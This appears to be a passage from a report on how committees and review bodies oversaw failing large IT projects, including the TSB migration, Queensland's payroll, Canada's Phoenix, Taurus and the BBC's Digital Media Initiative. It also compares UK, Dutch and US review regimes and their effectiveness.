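Keil and Mähring recommend setting limits on cost and delay in advance, and deciding then what to do when a project reaches them. At EuroBank, a limit of 50% over budget would have forced a review by the ninth month, about nine months before the committee approved a budget more than twice the original. But Keil and colleagues point out that a company that cancels every suspicious project will also cancel some good ones. EuroBank's project was arguably a good one, so an automatic halt and review would have served the bank better than automatic cancellation.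 The bank would also have needed to stop the committee from raising the limit, because the committee had already shown that it would approve a larger budget when the old one ran out.

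## What did inquiries into major IT failures find about the committees in charge?

EuroBank is a pseudonym, so outsiders can't check what happened in its steering committee. Official inquiries name the organisation, and their investigators can usually read its minutes and emails. Five such inquiries cover very different failures: the British bank TSB's move to new computers, two government payroll systems, the Post Office's accounting system and a data breach at a credit bureau. TSB is the most useful case because its regulator traced the decision to go live almost day by day.

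### A bank with plenty of committees

TSB had about 5.2 million customers and still ran on the computers of its former owner, Lloyds. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and expected to save about £160 million a year by moving it to a British version of Sabadell's own system. Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run the new system. TSB also had a fallback, a "carve-out" in which another company would run a copy of the Lloyds system for it.

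The fullest account of what followed is the *Final Notice* (2022) in which the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) explained why it was fining TSB. The bank seems to have had enough committees. Its board had the final say on the move, the board's audit committee followed the programme, and its risk committee watched for effects on ordinary business. Below them were an executive committee, a second executive group that ran the programme, a Migration Delivery Committee and a Migration Testing Forum. A risk team and internal auditors checked the managers' work, and consultants wrote more than 40 reports. For much of the programme, the board also had independent advisers to help it ask "the right questions of the executives".

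Sabadell wanted the move finished by the end of 2017, and managers planned backwards from that date. They told the board the plan was "aspirational". In December 2015, the board decided it was inclined to prefer the move to the carve-out, but it did not discuss how to check whether SABIS could do the job. The board had some reason for confidence, because SABIS's parent had already moved seven banks onto its system in Spain. But SABIS had never adapted the system for Britain or managed a large number of British subcontractors. The evidence the PRA found for the two-year timetable was the plan itself and the fact that investors had already heard the date.

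### A forecast that the new plan ignored

By September 2017, TSB had little chance of moving to the new system in November, so its executives made a new plan. A consultancy had looked at how fast the system was passing its acceptance tests, in which staff check that each function does what the business needs. At the rate of the previous five months, passing all the tests would take 33 weeks, until May 2018. Passing a reduced set of 38,848 tests would take 23 weeks, until the end of February.

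The executives' plan included 39,278 tests, slightly more than the reduced set. It scheduled testing to start later, but still to be nearly finished by the end of December. The plan assumed that SABIS could fix every urgent fault before Christmas and that testing would find no new business defects. On 29 September, more than three weeks before the board saw the plan, TSB had announced that the move would take place in the first quarter of 2018.

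The risk team told the board that the assumptions were reasonable but that it had not had time for detailed checks. The internal auditors were satisfied overall but had not tested whether SABIS had the capacity to do the work. The board approved the plan on 24 October, and the PRA concluded that the board had not challenged the plan enough. Functional testing was still going on in April, and TSB finished it only by postponing some features. Even for the reduced set of features, the consultancy's forecast was too optimistic.

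A director without technical expertise could have asked when testing would finish at the current rate. Supporters of general business judgment expect a non-expert board to ask this sort of question.

The new plan included 15 guiding principles meant to keep the move safe. Three of them required TSB to do fewer kinds of work at the same time, complete a clean trial of the data transfer before the dress rehearsals, and hold a separate round of retests after fixing faults. In January 2018, the risk team warned the executives that TSB would struggle to follow any of the three if it moved in April, but TSB kept the date and broke all of them.

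### The test that a committee required and staff skipped

TSB's new system had two data centres that were supposed to share the customers. TSB planned to test both together under a heavy load. On 28 February 2018, the Migration Testing Forum discussed a proposal to test only one, and TSB decided to keep to the original plan.

SABIS then proposed testing only one of the two centres, and TSB's IT staff agreed. Testing both would have taken cash machines out of service for three or four hours, and the staff believed the centres were identical. They reasoned that if one centre could carry the load alone, two could carry it easily. They didn't record the decision, take it back to the forum or tell the committees above it, because they considered it a purely technical matter.

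The two centres were not set up correctly to work together. After the launch, some customers who logged in at one centre had their next request sent to the other, which had no record of them, so they saw messages saying their session had expired. The PRA cautiously calls the missing test a lost opportunity "to potentially identify some of the configuration issues". But the case shows that a good committee decision achieves little if staff can reverse it without telling the committee.

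The board had almost no chance of noticing the risk of testing only one data centre. The 65-page test report mentioned that the tests had used one centre, but presented this as reassuring because two centres should perform better. Executives relied on a two-page summary that did not mention this risk, and they received it at 5.19 pm on the day before the board's final meeting.

### How the supplier's caveats disappeared

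TSB asked SABIS to confirm in writing that the system would perform as promised. On 4 April, SABIS asked its four most critical suppliers to confirm that they were ready, and three had replied by the next day. SABIS then wrote to TSB that some tests were unfinished, but "we feel comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern". All but one of the confirmations came with outstanding tasks or tests. The PRA said they were to some extent statements of "good intention or expectations" rather than facts about completed work.

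Instead of the letter, the board's papers had one paragraph from TSB's IT department, stating that SABIS was ready and that its confirmation could be relied on. TSB never asked for an updated letter after the remaining tests were finished. The suppliers' caveats had to pass through SABIS and the IT department, and most were lost before they reached the board, much as bad news is when it passes through several managers.

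The board had an earlier warning in October 2017, when the chief risk officer wrote in a monthly report that TSB still could not understand its exposure to SABIS's services, which depended on 85 subcontractors. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620, according to its *Final Notice* to him. The law firm Freshfields takes the decision to mean that he should have investigated further and challenged SABIS, particularly given the problems during preparation.

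### Two weeks in April

On 8 April 2018, the risk team stopped overseeing the programme at the executive committee's request. The executives didn't want to distract people who were already short of time, and they wanted to avoid new demands that nobody would have time to meet. The second reason is hard to defend, since finding new problems was the team's job.

Two days later, the board agreed to give Lloyds formal notice, which ended the carve-out option. In 2015, the board had insisted that it must not give up this fallback and then find the move unworkable. Each executive had to sign an attestation that their part of the bank was ready, and on 10 April none of the attestations was complete. A director had asked earlier whether the programme had kept to its guiding principles, and the executives now admitted in a short paper that it had not. The board asked for an overall judgment on whether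 the testing was adequate, and the executives said they would provide one on 18 April.

The board therefore gave up its fallback, the carve-out, eight days before it would learn whether the testing was good enough. It could still have postponed the move, and TSB had a spare date in May.

On 18 April, the board considered a 972-page memo recommending the move. Eight essential functions, including parts of card services and fraud operations, still had to pass their tests or get a workaround, and four of the 12 attestations were missing. Five days earlier, the PRA had written that it was worried about unfinished functions and inadequate testing. The board discussed these concerns and decided that the executives had dealt with them. It left the final decision to a subcommittee, which approved the move the next day after hearing that the remaining problems had been fixed or had an acceptable alternative.

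The PRA's account and an earlier review by the law firm Slaughter and May identify several questions that the directors did not press:

- What did it mean that no executive had yet signed an attestation on 10 April?
- How much risk had TSB added by breaking three of its own principles?
- Had the auditors judged SABIS on services as complex as the ones about to start? (They had used simpler services that were already running.)
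- What had the risk team left out when it described its coverage of some testing as limited?
- Should TSB move nearly all its customers in one weekend, or in stages?

Directors could have asked all of these without a technical background, although they might have needed one to judge the answers.

### The damage, and TSB's defence

TSB moved its customers on the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and customers who couldn't log in overwhelmed the call centres and all 550 branches. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) counts 225,492 complaints and says normal service returned on 10 December. According to Computer Weekly's *TSB programme pulled apart in report on IT meltdown*, fraud attacks peaked at 70 times their usual level. Tech Monitor puts the cost to the bank at £366 million. The two regulators fined TSB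 another £48.65 million in 2022, and Technology's Legal Edge's *Managing migration and go live risk* (2023) reports that TSB paid customers about £32.7 million.

TSB's board hired Slaughter and May to investigate, and published the firm's report in November 2019. The firm concluded that the system was not ready and SABIS was not ready to run it. Williams (2019) reported in The Independent that the firm accused the board of lacking "common sense", but also found that the head of IT had failed to alert management to the problems. Computer Weekly quotes the firm's finding that managers had not offered the board any alternative to moving in a single weekend. The PRA recorded TSB's reasons for choosing a single weekend, including cost, the difficulty of running two systems at once and a belief that Lloyds opposed moving in stages. These are respectable reasons, but Slaughter and May found that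 the board had never substantively discussed them.

TSB and its investigators, Slaughter and May, disagreed about the number of open defects at the launch. Slaughter and May counted 4,424. TSB counted 4,396, of which it considered only 98 relevant to the move. Slaughter and May replied that TSB had reached the lower figure by wrongly excluding whole categories. A board that receives only a total can't tell which count is right.

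TSB's board published a reply with the report, citing nine successful dress rehearsals and earlier transfers, a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, attestations from executives, and written and oral assurances from suppliers (TSB, 2019). It said the reports directors saw had "signalled readiness" and outside experts had judged the programme's governance to be rigorous. TSB's former chief executive, Paul Pester, was harsher, complaining of a "scattergun approach", according to City AM's *TSB IT meltdown*.

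TSB's board has a good defence on the data centres, since nobody had told it that testing only one of them was a risk. Its defence on the rest is weaker, because a pilot with 1,600 people can't show what happens when millions log in, and the suppliers' assurances were partly promises. The experts praised TSB's governance, and its structure was impressive, but a review of the structure would not have caught a decision that staff made outside it.

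Finextra's *TSB testing inadequate ahead of IT migration* describes a report IBM made a week after the launch, which said IBM had seen no sign of rigorous criteria for going live. TSB replied that IBM's findings were early hypotheses after three days' work. IBM's claim seems too broad, since TSB had an elaborate set of criteria, but some of TSB's answers to them rested on poor evidence.

### Queensland's payroll and its 2,422 known defects

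In March 2010, Queensland's health department launched a new payroll system for about 78,000 employees, and many of them went without pay for weeks. IBM had become the main contractor in December 2007, and GovTech Review's *Qld Health payroll report slams worst-ever IT project* gives the original launch date as July 2008. The state's premier, Newman (2013), put the contract price at A$6.194 million. *Evidence of Testing* (Ross, 2013) quotes an estimate from the later commission of inquiry that the system would cost about A$1.2 billion over eight years. Ross was not a disinterested source, because his firm had worked on the testing and felt vindicated by the findings.

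According to the Queensland Government (2013), the project's board approved the launch of the new payroll system when it had 2,422 known defects. The TSB dispute is a reason to be cautious about such totals, since many of these defects may have been trivial. But the board can't have believed the system was free of defects. The old payroll system was near the end of its life, so delaying the launch was risky too.

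Chesterman (2013), the retired judge who led the commission, examined the testing and the launch decision in *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry Report* but put much of the blame elsewhere. According to iTnews' *IBM should never have been appointed, finds Qld payroll inquiry*, the commission harshly criticized how the state chose IBM, as well as decisions by senior officials and contractors. The state had also settled with IBM on terms that left it unable to recover any money. Officials had feared what would happen to the payroll without IBM's support, but Chesterman found that they had not investigated properly and that ending IBM's services carried no risk of catastrophic collapse.

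IBM accepted some responsibility but rejected many of the findings, according to Technology Decisions' *Queensland Government bans IBM from future contracts*. A new government had set up the inquiry into its predecessor's project, and its ministers used the results to attack the opposition. That is a reason to trust the ministers' summaries less than the commission itself, which heard 60 witnesses over 36 days of public hearings.

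### How Phoenix stayed within its budget

Canada's Phoenix system was supposed to pay 290,000 federal employees and save about C$70 million a year. It went live in two stages, in February and April 2016. By June 2017, the government had overpaid or underpaid employees by a total of over C$520 million. About half of the employees in the system had an error in one April 2017 payment, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018).

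The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, approved C$155 million to build the system in 2009. Three years later, IBM estimated the cost at C$274 million. The three executives in charge removed or postponed more than 100 important functions, including the processing of back pay, left some functions untested and reduced staff. They did not ask the Treasury Board for more money, and the department did not tell it about the cuts or how they might affect the promised savings.

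Keil and Mähring's advice to set limits on cost and delay in advance would not have helped much with Phoenix, which looked affordable because its managers kept the cost down by making the system worse. A useful limit would also have covered what the system could do, so that dropping the back-pay function would have sent the project back to the ministers.

The executives had planned to try Phoenix in one department first, but in June 2015 they cancelled this pilot because the system had major defects and rescheduling the pilot would have delayed the launch. Those defects were also a strong reason to delay the launch. When the auditors later checked 111 of the 984 functions planned for the launch, 30 were missing. Of the other 81, a fifth had failed their tests, and the department had not retested them.

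Senior officials heard very late about whether the Phoenix pay system was ready. Thirty deputy and associate deputy ministers, who are senior civil servants in Canada, received a briefing on its readiness on 29 January 2016. On 11 February, the consultancy Gartner finished its review of whether departments were ready. The Deputy Minister responsible for Phoenix received a briefing on the launch decision on 18 February, six days before the first stage. According to ITBusiness.ca's *Auditor general calls Phoenix pay system rollout an ‘incomprehensible failure’*, this official had received no independent information showing that the system or the departments were not ready. Three people held the post during the project, which probably made the gaps harder to spot.

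Global News reports that the Auditor General believed the executives either didn't understand the warnings or ignored them. Expert help might fix the first problem, but the second needs someone with the power to overrule the executives. The audit does not establish which it was. In *Message from the Auditor General of Canada* (2018), the Auditor General admitted that the audit could list the project's mistakes but "cannot explain why the failure happened."

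### Failures without a launch decision

The Post Office's Horizon system did its worst damage long after its launch in 1999. It sometimes showed false shortfalls in branch accounts, and courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches, mostly after prosecutions by the Post Office. In the first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, the retired judge Wyn Williams found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result. He also found that some senior employees knew, or should have known, that the older version of Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office insisted that the system's data was always accurate.

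That volume covers the harm and the compensation and doesn't rule on what the directors should have done. But the inquiry's hearings revealed large gaps in what they knew. In 2013, a barrister advised the Post Office that its main expert witness had failed to disclose faults he knew about, and former directors testified that they had not seen this advice at the time. From 2014, the board had a subcommittee on the branch managers' complaints. In 2016, the chairman received another barrister's review of how the Post Office had handled the complaints and, on legal advice, did not share it with the rest of the board.

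No committee approved the mistake that left the credit bureau Equifax open to attack. According to a December 2018 staff report from the US House oversight committee, Equifax learned in March 2017 of a flaw in software it used. Its security team emailed more than 400 people, telling them to fix the flaw within 48 hours, and later raised it at a meeting, but nobody fixed it on one old system that consumers used to dispute their records. Attackers had access from May until the end of July and took data on about 148 million people. A monitoring device had been unable to inspect the system's traffic for 19 months because a security certificate had expired.

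Equifax's board had a technology committee, but the full board did not hear about the breach until late August, several weeks after staff found it. In their report, House staff called the breach "entirely preventable" and blamed a gap in responsibility between the security and IT departments, along with old, complicated systems. Equifax disputed many of the findings and complained that it had only hours to check the report. A board committee could hardly have installed the security patch itself, but it could have asked for proof that staff were carrying out patching instructions, instead of just hearing that the company had a policy.

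### Patterns across the five cases

| Case | Main oversight bodies | What they knew | What they did | What investigators mainly blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSB | Board, board committees, executive committees | Testing was late and principles broken, but not the risk of testing one data centre | Gave up the fallback, then approved the launch | Planning, testing, risk management and control of the supplier |
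| Queensland Health | Project board | The system had many defects | Approved the launch | Choice of IBM, officials' decisions, settlement |
| Phoenix | Treasury Board, Deputy Minister | Treasury Board not told of cuts; Deputy Minister had no independent warning | Approved the budget in 2009; the launch went ahead in 2016 | Project management and oversight |
| Horizon | Board, subcommittee on complaints | Directors did not see important legal advice | Kept defending the system | Insisting the data was accurate (first volume) |
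| Equifax | Board technology committee, security managers | Managers knew of the flaw; the board heard of the breach weeks late | Ordered a fix but did not make sure it happened | Divided responsibility and old systems |

In all three launches, managers accepted less testing or a less complete system to protect a deadline or a budget. This is the clearest pattern the launches share, and it probably made each project seem in better shape to its overseers than it was.

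Oversight bodies also depended heavily on the people they were supposed to check. TSB's directors relied on the IT department's word about SABIS, Canada's Deputy Minister relied on the Phoenix executives, and the Post Office's directors relied on managers and lawyers who were defending the organisation. People below the committees also often made important decisions. TSB's staff skipped the test of both data centres, and Phoenix's executives cut functions without going back to the body that had approved the original plan.

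Other causes appear in only one case each. The Queensland commission's findings about how the state chose a contractor have no close equivalent in the other four. Only TSB moved millions of bank customers in a weekend with no way to reverse the move, and only the Post Office used its system's output to prosecute people. These causes may still matter elsewhere, but the five inquiries provide no evidence that they are common.

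Some committees approved bad projects despite knowing about serious problems. Queensland's project board launched a system with a long list of known defects. TSB's board knew that testing had overrun, that the programme had broken its principles, that some features would be missing and that the regulator was worried. It lacked one crucial fact, but what it knew would have justified a delay. Like EuroBank's committee, TSB's board was close to the end of a long project, and the people who had run the project were recommending that it continue.

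### Why failure looks obvious afterwards

Public inquiries examine only IT projects that went wrong. Many successful projects must also have had late tests, nervous regulators and suppliers who promised that the last few problems would soon be fixed, so finding these signs in a failed project doesn't show how well they predict failure.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 large launches fail badly, and that serious warning signs are present in nine of the 10 failures and 54 of the 90 successes. Inquiries into the failures would find warning signs 90% of the time, but only nine of the 63 launches with warning signs fail, or about 14%. Of the 37 launches without them, one fails, or about 3%. The signs are well worth knowing about, but a board that cancelled every launch with warning signs would cancel six good ones for each bad one. A short delay would often make more sense.

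Queensland's payroll project was part of a plan to combine services across government departments. Chesterman quotes a Western Australian regulator's finding that no Australian government had managed a fully successful project of this kind. If all such projects struggle whatever their committees do, the plan to combine services may have contributed more to the payroll failure than the oversight did.

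Hindsight also changes how the decision looks, because it is now known that TSB's data centres were wrongly configured. In early 2018, staff had assurances from specialist suppliers, an outside review of the infrastructure, and some services already running from both centres. They were weighing an interruption to cash machines that was sure to happen against a fault they had no particular reason to expect. Technology's Legal Edge also notes how much hindsight helps in judging what TSB could have done.

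Warnings written before the failure are better evidence. In July 2017 the PRA warned that delays "could put pressure on TSB to cut corners", and the consultancy made its 33-week forecast that September. The Phoenix executives cancelled their pilot because of defects they already knew about. But investigators choose which old documents to quote, and a gloomy memo that proved right is more likely to get attention than a reassuring one that proved wrong.

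Investigators have their own interests and limits. The PRA had followed TSB's programme for years without stopping it, so it had some reason to stress the bank's failings over its own. TSB received a 30% discount on its fines for settling, which gave it a reason not to contest every finding. Canada's auditors did not examine the earlier decision to centralise the staff who process pay, a plan that replaced about 1,200 positions with 550. If that decision caused many of the errors, an audit of the software project would attribute too many of them to the software.

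These problems matter less for explaining how a particular decision went wrong. The PRA could establish that the suppliers' caveats never reached TSB's board without knowing whether the same thing happens at banks whose migrations succeed. To find out whether the board was unusually careless, researchers could give experienced directors the papers from TSB and from several successful migrations, with the names and outcomes removed, and ask which launches they would have delayed.

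## When have reviewers stopped or changed a failing technology project?

A committee that ends a bad project early leaves no disaster for an inquiry to investigate, so evidence of successful oversight has to come from other sources. Overseers have sometimes stopped large projects, including the London Stock Exchange's Taurus system in 1993 and the BBC's Digital Media Initiative in 2013. In both cases they did more than approve what the project team wanted, but only after long delays.

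### Taurus

The Stock Exchange wanted Taurus to transfer shares electronically instead of with paper certificates. *Riding a tiger* (Drummond, 1998) reconstructs the project from interviews, documents and press reports. The original idea would have taken about six months to build, but the firms that would use the system wanted different things, and the Exchange combined 17 designs into one. Taurus was due in October 1991. By the middle of that year it was 100% behind schedule and had used up its budget. Reviewers at that point asked only how much more time and money the project needed.

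A monitoring group that included bankers and fund managers met every month and asked the technical team whether Taurus had progressed. The team usually said yes, but "you are no nearer the end, because the end keeps moving." In early 1993 the team postponed testing again, and the group decided to act. The Exchange cancelled Taurus three days later.

The Exchange's board also had a new report from a partner at the accountancy firm Coopers & Lybrand, whom it had asked to investigate about six weeks earlier, according to The Independent. He found that Taurus would need another two to three years and could cost up to twice as much. He wasn't independent, because his firm had helped the design team since 1989, but that makes his conclusion more believable, since the firm had good reasons to defend the project.

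By then the Exchange had spent £75 million according to Tech Monitor, or over £80 million according to Drummond, and it could salvage nothing. City firms had spent an estimated £400 million preparing for the system.

The monitoring group had been asking a sensible question for more than a year, but it waited to act. One member thought the technical team was sincerely optimistic, and that it would have taken "a phenomenal effort" to prove the team wrong. That burden fell on the sceptics, but the Exchange had removed its external monitors, the accountancy firm Touche Ross, to save money. City firms had also asked for many of the changes that made Taurus so complicated. Most were trivial individually but damaging in combination.

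Nobody can know whether Taurus would eventually have worked. But after the cancellation, the London market cut the time it took to settle trades from three weeks to five days while still using paper, so it achieved one of the project's main aims without the system.

### The Digital Media Initiative

The BBC wanted its staff to edit, store and share video from their desks. It took over the work from its contractor, Siemens, in 2009, and the following year the BBC Trust, then the corporation's governing body, approved a budget of £133.6 million. The National Audit Office's *Digital Media Initiative* (2014) describes what happened next:

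- In February 2012, the BBC's project management office rated the project red and suggested that the finance committee consider stopping it. The committee decided that the BBC could finish the project and let it continue.
- In May, after a serious technical setback, the executive board asked for a review. A senior manager whose department was supposed to use the system raised concerns, and a former employee warned the Trust that it, parliament and the auditors might have been misled.
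- In June the executive board finally received the red rating, and in July so did the Trust.
- In October the executive board halted most of the work, and in May 2013 it cancelled the project with the Trust's approval.

The BBC had spent £125.9 million (94% of the approved budget), or £98.4 million after a settlement with Siemens, and the true cost of finishing was unknown. The executive board never had a technical assessment of whether the system could be completed. It relied on the delays, changes in the industry and the fact that the intended users no longer wanted the software. Some of them had already bought alternatives, including an £800,000 storage system for BBC Sport. This was reasonable evidence for stopping, because even a working system would have wasted money if its intended users didn't want it.

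The delay seems to have happened mainly because nobody outside the project was checking it. There was no audit or independent review between early 2011 and July 2012. The BBC had planned an internal audit for 2011 but postponed it to spare the project team the extra work. Routine reports reached the executive board six to eleven weeks after each quarter ended, and the one that should have carried the first red rating never arrived.

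The head of the National Audit Office concluded that with better governance the BBC would have recognised the difficulties "much earlier than May 2012." That judgment was made with hindsight, but in January 2011 the auditors had already warned that the BBC had no independent technical assessment of its design. The BBC had commissioned an assessment, but it covered only part of the system, and the BBC did too little about the faults it found.

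### Britain's gates and traffic lights

These two organisations arranged special reviews once they were worried. Some governments review large projects routinely, often at stage gates, which are fixed points where a project must pass a review before it can continue. Britain's Gateway reviews are the best-known example. Their five gates cover the business case, the delivery plan, the decision to invest, readiness for service and, once the system is running, its benefits.

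The National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA) now oversees this system. Each project also receives a "delivery confidence" rating of green, amber or red (NISTA, 2026). The project's senior responsible owner, the official answerable for it, supplies a rating every quarter. If NISTA has reviewed or actively supported the project in the past six months, it publishes its own rating instead. The published totals combine both kinds of rating, so they include some from the officials who have the most to lose from a red rating.

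NISTA gives advice, and departments remain responsible for their projects. Its reviews have more force when a project needs the Treasury's approval to spend money, because the Treasury can refuse.

In March 2026 the portfolio contained 189 projects. Of these, 29 were rated green, 109 amber and 34 red, and 17 were exempt from having a rating published. Only 22 were classed as IT projects, though many of the others depend heavily on software. The share rated red had risen from 15% to 18% in a year, which NISTA attributes mainly to projects joining and leaving the portfolio. A red rating means that success appears unachievable unless something changes, but NISTA stresses that it doesn't mean a project will fail.

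Over the year, 42 projects left the portfolio. Departments reported that 26 had met their objectives. Seven closed early, about 3% of the 213 projects in the portfolio a year before. Only three of the 42 had a red rating when they left, so at least four of the seven early closures were not rated red. Ministers may have closed them because priorities or budgets changed. The figures don't show whether reviews caused any of the closures or how many weak projects improved because of reviews.

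In April 2026, NISTA cut the portfolio to about 80 projects and left departments to oversee the rest. Its reviewers can now spend more time on each project, but over a hundred projects have lost this central scrutiny.

### The Dutch duty to explain

The Netherlands created an independent body, the Adviescollege ICT-toetsing, to review government IT after a parliamentary inquiry led by the politician Ton Elias. According to its annual report, *Jaarrapportage 2025* (2026), ministries, the police and several other public bodies must notify it of any project with an IT component above €5 million. It chooses which projects to investigate based on their budget, their effect on society, any warning signs and how much others could learn from them. If a project is not far enough along to examine, the reviewers wait.

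The reviewers publish their advice, and the minister normally has 28 days to send parliament a reply. The minister can depart from the advice but has to defend that choice in cabinet.

The reviewers completed 20 investigations in 2025, two of them confidential, and decided not to investigate another 24 projects. In June, Adviescollege ICT-toetsing (2025) told the agency responsible for unemployment benefits to spend more time on testing and set a realistic launch date. In September, it advised the same agency to thoroughly revise its plan for rebuilding a disability benefits system. TSB's directors could have benefited from similar advice on testing and launch dates before they approved their bank's move.

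Ministers said they would follow most of the advice, and the annual report records only one refusal, about rebuilding a government message-handling system called Digipoort. But the reviewers complain that ministers' replies often don't explain what will change or when. A vague promise is easier for a minister to give than a refusal, because only a refusal has to be defended in cabinet.

Some replies are more specific. After the reviewers examined new software for counting election results, the minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the project would have milestones and interim deliveries in 2026. That changes the plan, but it doesn't show that the software will be better. The annual report counts pieces of advice, not projects that ministers stopped or repaired, so it can't show how much difference the reviews make.

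### TechStat and the law that followed

In January 2010, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, began holding "TechStat" sessions on struggling IT projects. It later told government agencies to hold their own. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has examined both the sessions and the law that followed. A typical agency session works like this:

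1. Officials pick a project that seems to be in trouble, using risk ratings on a public website called the IT Dashboard and other evidence.
2. A review team prepares most of the analysis, with help from the project's managers.
3. The agency's chief information officer leads a one-hour meeting with those managers and other senior officials.
4. The agency records what has to be done, by whom and by when, and follows up.

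GAO's *Information Technology* (2013) counted 79 OMB-led sessions on 55 projects. OMB reported that four projects were cancelled and 11 reduced in scope. GAO separately identified four projects that agencies ended after an OMB session, though the sessions may not have been the cause. One session had a clearer effect, leading the National Archives to take six corrective steps on its electronic records system, including halting a year's development funding until it had a strategic plan.

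The agencies' own sessions rarely stopped a project. Of 294 sessions, 2% ended in termination, 1% in a halt and 1% in a smaller project. Agencies classed 49% as having sped up delivery and 42% as having "improved governance", which could include either replacing a failing manager or adding another meeting. Federal News Radio (2015) reported that many agencies used the sessions to reinforce solutions they had already developed. In those cases the reviewers did not find the solution, but a session can still be useful if it gives someone the authority to carry it out.

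In December 2014, Congress passed a much stronger rule as part of a law known as FITARA. If an agency's chief information officer rates a major project high-risk for four quarters in a row, the agency must review it. If the project is still high-risk a year after the review, OMB must refuse new development money until the officer decides the causes have been dealt with. The Defense Department is exempt from the funding rule.

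Mandatory reviews of high-risk projects seem to have hardly worked at all. GAO's *IT Portfolio Management* (2024) identified 17 projects at eight agencies that had been high-risk long enough to require a review. Five agencies held no reviews, and the other three held reviews that did not meet the law's requirements. OMB wasn't following any of its three duties for high-risk projects, including the duty to refuse them funding. OMB disputed parts of the audit and said it had scaled back some of its oversight because of limited resources.

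The rule also depends on the agency's rating of its own project. In 2016, GAO found that chief information officers generally rated projects as less risky than GAO's auditors did. An officer can avoid a review or the loss of funding by giving a project a slightly better rating once a year.

### Savings claimed and savings checked

OMB said that TechStat had saved almost $4 billion, about $3 billion from its own sessions and $900 million from those the agencies ran. When GAO asked for evidence, OMB did not provide the calculations, the list of projects or an account of how anyone had checked the savings. OMB replied that it was confident in the figures and that calling them invalid was speculative. OMB is right that an unverified figure isn't necessarily false, but only OMB could have verified this one.

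GAO found documents supporting $22.2 million of savings and avoided costs at the four agencies it studied. That figure can't be compared directly with the $4 billion, which covers the whole government. The two largest savings came from retiring part of a system for assessing security risks and from removing duplicated work at the Food and Drug Administration.

Even a well-documented saving can be hard to interpret. Suppose an agency cancels a project that would have cost another $100 million, then spends $80 million on a replacement. It could report $100 million in avoided costs, though taxpayers would be only $20 million better off.

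Reported savings can be unreliable, as shown by a related programme of annual reviews that cover each agency's whole collection of IT projects. Ten agencies reported savings of $629 million from these reviews between 2012 and 2023. The Interior Department claimed about $91 million of this, but apparently none of it came from the reviews. According to GAO, the department had wrongly attributed $38 million to them, and OMB had moved the other $53 million into their total from a different programme.

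### Which features seem to matter?

Four features might explain why some reviews change more than others: the reviewers can stop the project, they gather evidence independently of the project team, they carry out the review before most of the money is committed, and they publish their findings.

| Case | Power to stop | Independent evidence | Timing | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taurus | The board had it and used it | Partly; the reviewer's firm had worked on the design | Late | Not a regular part of the process |
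| Digital Media Initiative | The executive board used it, with the Trust's approval | Missing for about 18 months | Late | Auditors reported in 2011 and 2014 |
| UK reviews | Treasury approval, where required | For some ratings | From the business case onwards | Yearly ratings |
| Dutch reviews | Stays with ministers, who must justify departing from advice | Yes | Once there is enough to examine | Most advice |
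| TechStat | Agencies could halt or end projects | Partly; a review team prepares the analysis | After signs of trouble | Risk ratings public, session results mostly internal |
| FITARA | OMB must refuse new money, but GAO found that it did not follow the rule | No; the agency rates itself | After a year of high risk | Risk ratings |

Someone must have the power to stop a project, but that power isn't enough. The BBC's finance committee considered stopping a project in February 2012 and chose to continue, while OMB had a legal duty to withhold money and didn't follow it. Even a rule that stops projects automatically needs someone to enforce it.

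The evidence is strongest for independent information. GAO's comparison of ratings shows directly that people inside an agency tend to see less risk than outside auditors do. The BBC's project got into serious trouble during a long gap in independent checks, and the Exchange had removed its outside monitors before Taurus failed. These two cases can't prove that more checking would have led to an earlier decision, since the BBC failed to act properly on some of the checks it did have. But they support the reasoning behind embedding assessors in AI labs, where they don't have to rely only on what managers report.

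The case for reviewing projects early rests mostly on plausibility, because neither cancellation was early and the people who run the review systems don't publish what their early interventions achieved. But the arithmetic is persuasive. Suppose a government reviews 100 projects costing £10 million each, and 10 of them will otherwise produce nothing. Each review costs £200,000, including the cost of delay, so the reviews cost £20 million. They stop no good projects and five of the 10 bad ones, which would have cost £50 million to complete.

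- If the reviews happen after 30% of the money is spent, each cancellation saves £7 million. The total saving is £35 million, and the government gains £15 million after paying for the reviews.
- If they happen after 90% is spent, each cancellation saves £1 million. The total saving is £5 million, and the government loses £15 million.

Early reviews have less to examine, though, and may stop good projects by mistake. In the first case, the whole gain would disappear if reviewers also stopped three projects whose benefits would have exceeded their remaining costs by £5 million each. The BBC's early software releases went fairly well because they covered the easiest parts of the project, so a review that relied on them would have been too optimistic. A later National Audit Office report, *Management of the BBC's critical projects*, found that the BBC's oversight had improved, but that reviews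 could not give confidence in a project's value if nobody had defined its expected benefits at the start.

Some evidence supports publishing reviewers' findings. Dutch ministers have to answer advice in front of parliament, and at least one reply contained a specific change. In *Information Technology and Cybersecurity* (2026), GAO testified that public scorecards on agencies' compliance with FITARA had been effective for oversight. But GAO's *High-Risk Series* (2025) reported that federal IT projects still fail or run over budget too often, so publication has not solved the problem. A public rating can also give officials a reason to report less risk.

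None of these systems has a good comparison group, because reviewers rightly choose risky projects. A fairer test would take projects of similar risk and review a randomly chosen half, with the same auditors measuring the results of both halves.

### What reviews cost

Review bodies can be cheap to run. The Dutch one spent about €5.7 million in 2025 and examined projects with combined IT budgets of more than €1.1 billion, so its costs were about 0.5% of those budgets. That figure excludes the time people spent answering its questions and any delay to their work. Reviewers sometimes delay a project on purpose, for example by asking for more testing, but delay can be expensive if an old system is close to failing.

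Reviews also create paperwork, and a project can satisfy a reviewer by producing documents without becoming any safer. Commerce Department officials told GAO that they rated some projects high-risk while they waited for missing documents. GAO pointed out that a missing document might be trivial, but a missing test plan could indicate a serious problem. GAO also checked agencies against 15 requirements for TechStat sessions. The Department of Homeland Security met them all, which shows that it ran its sessions properly but doesn't show whether its projects improved.

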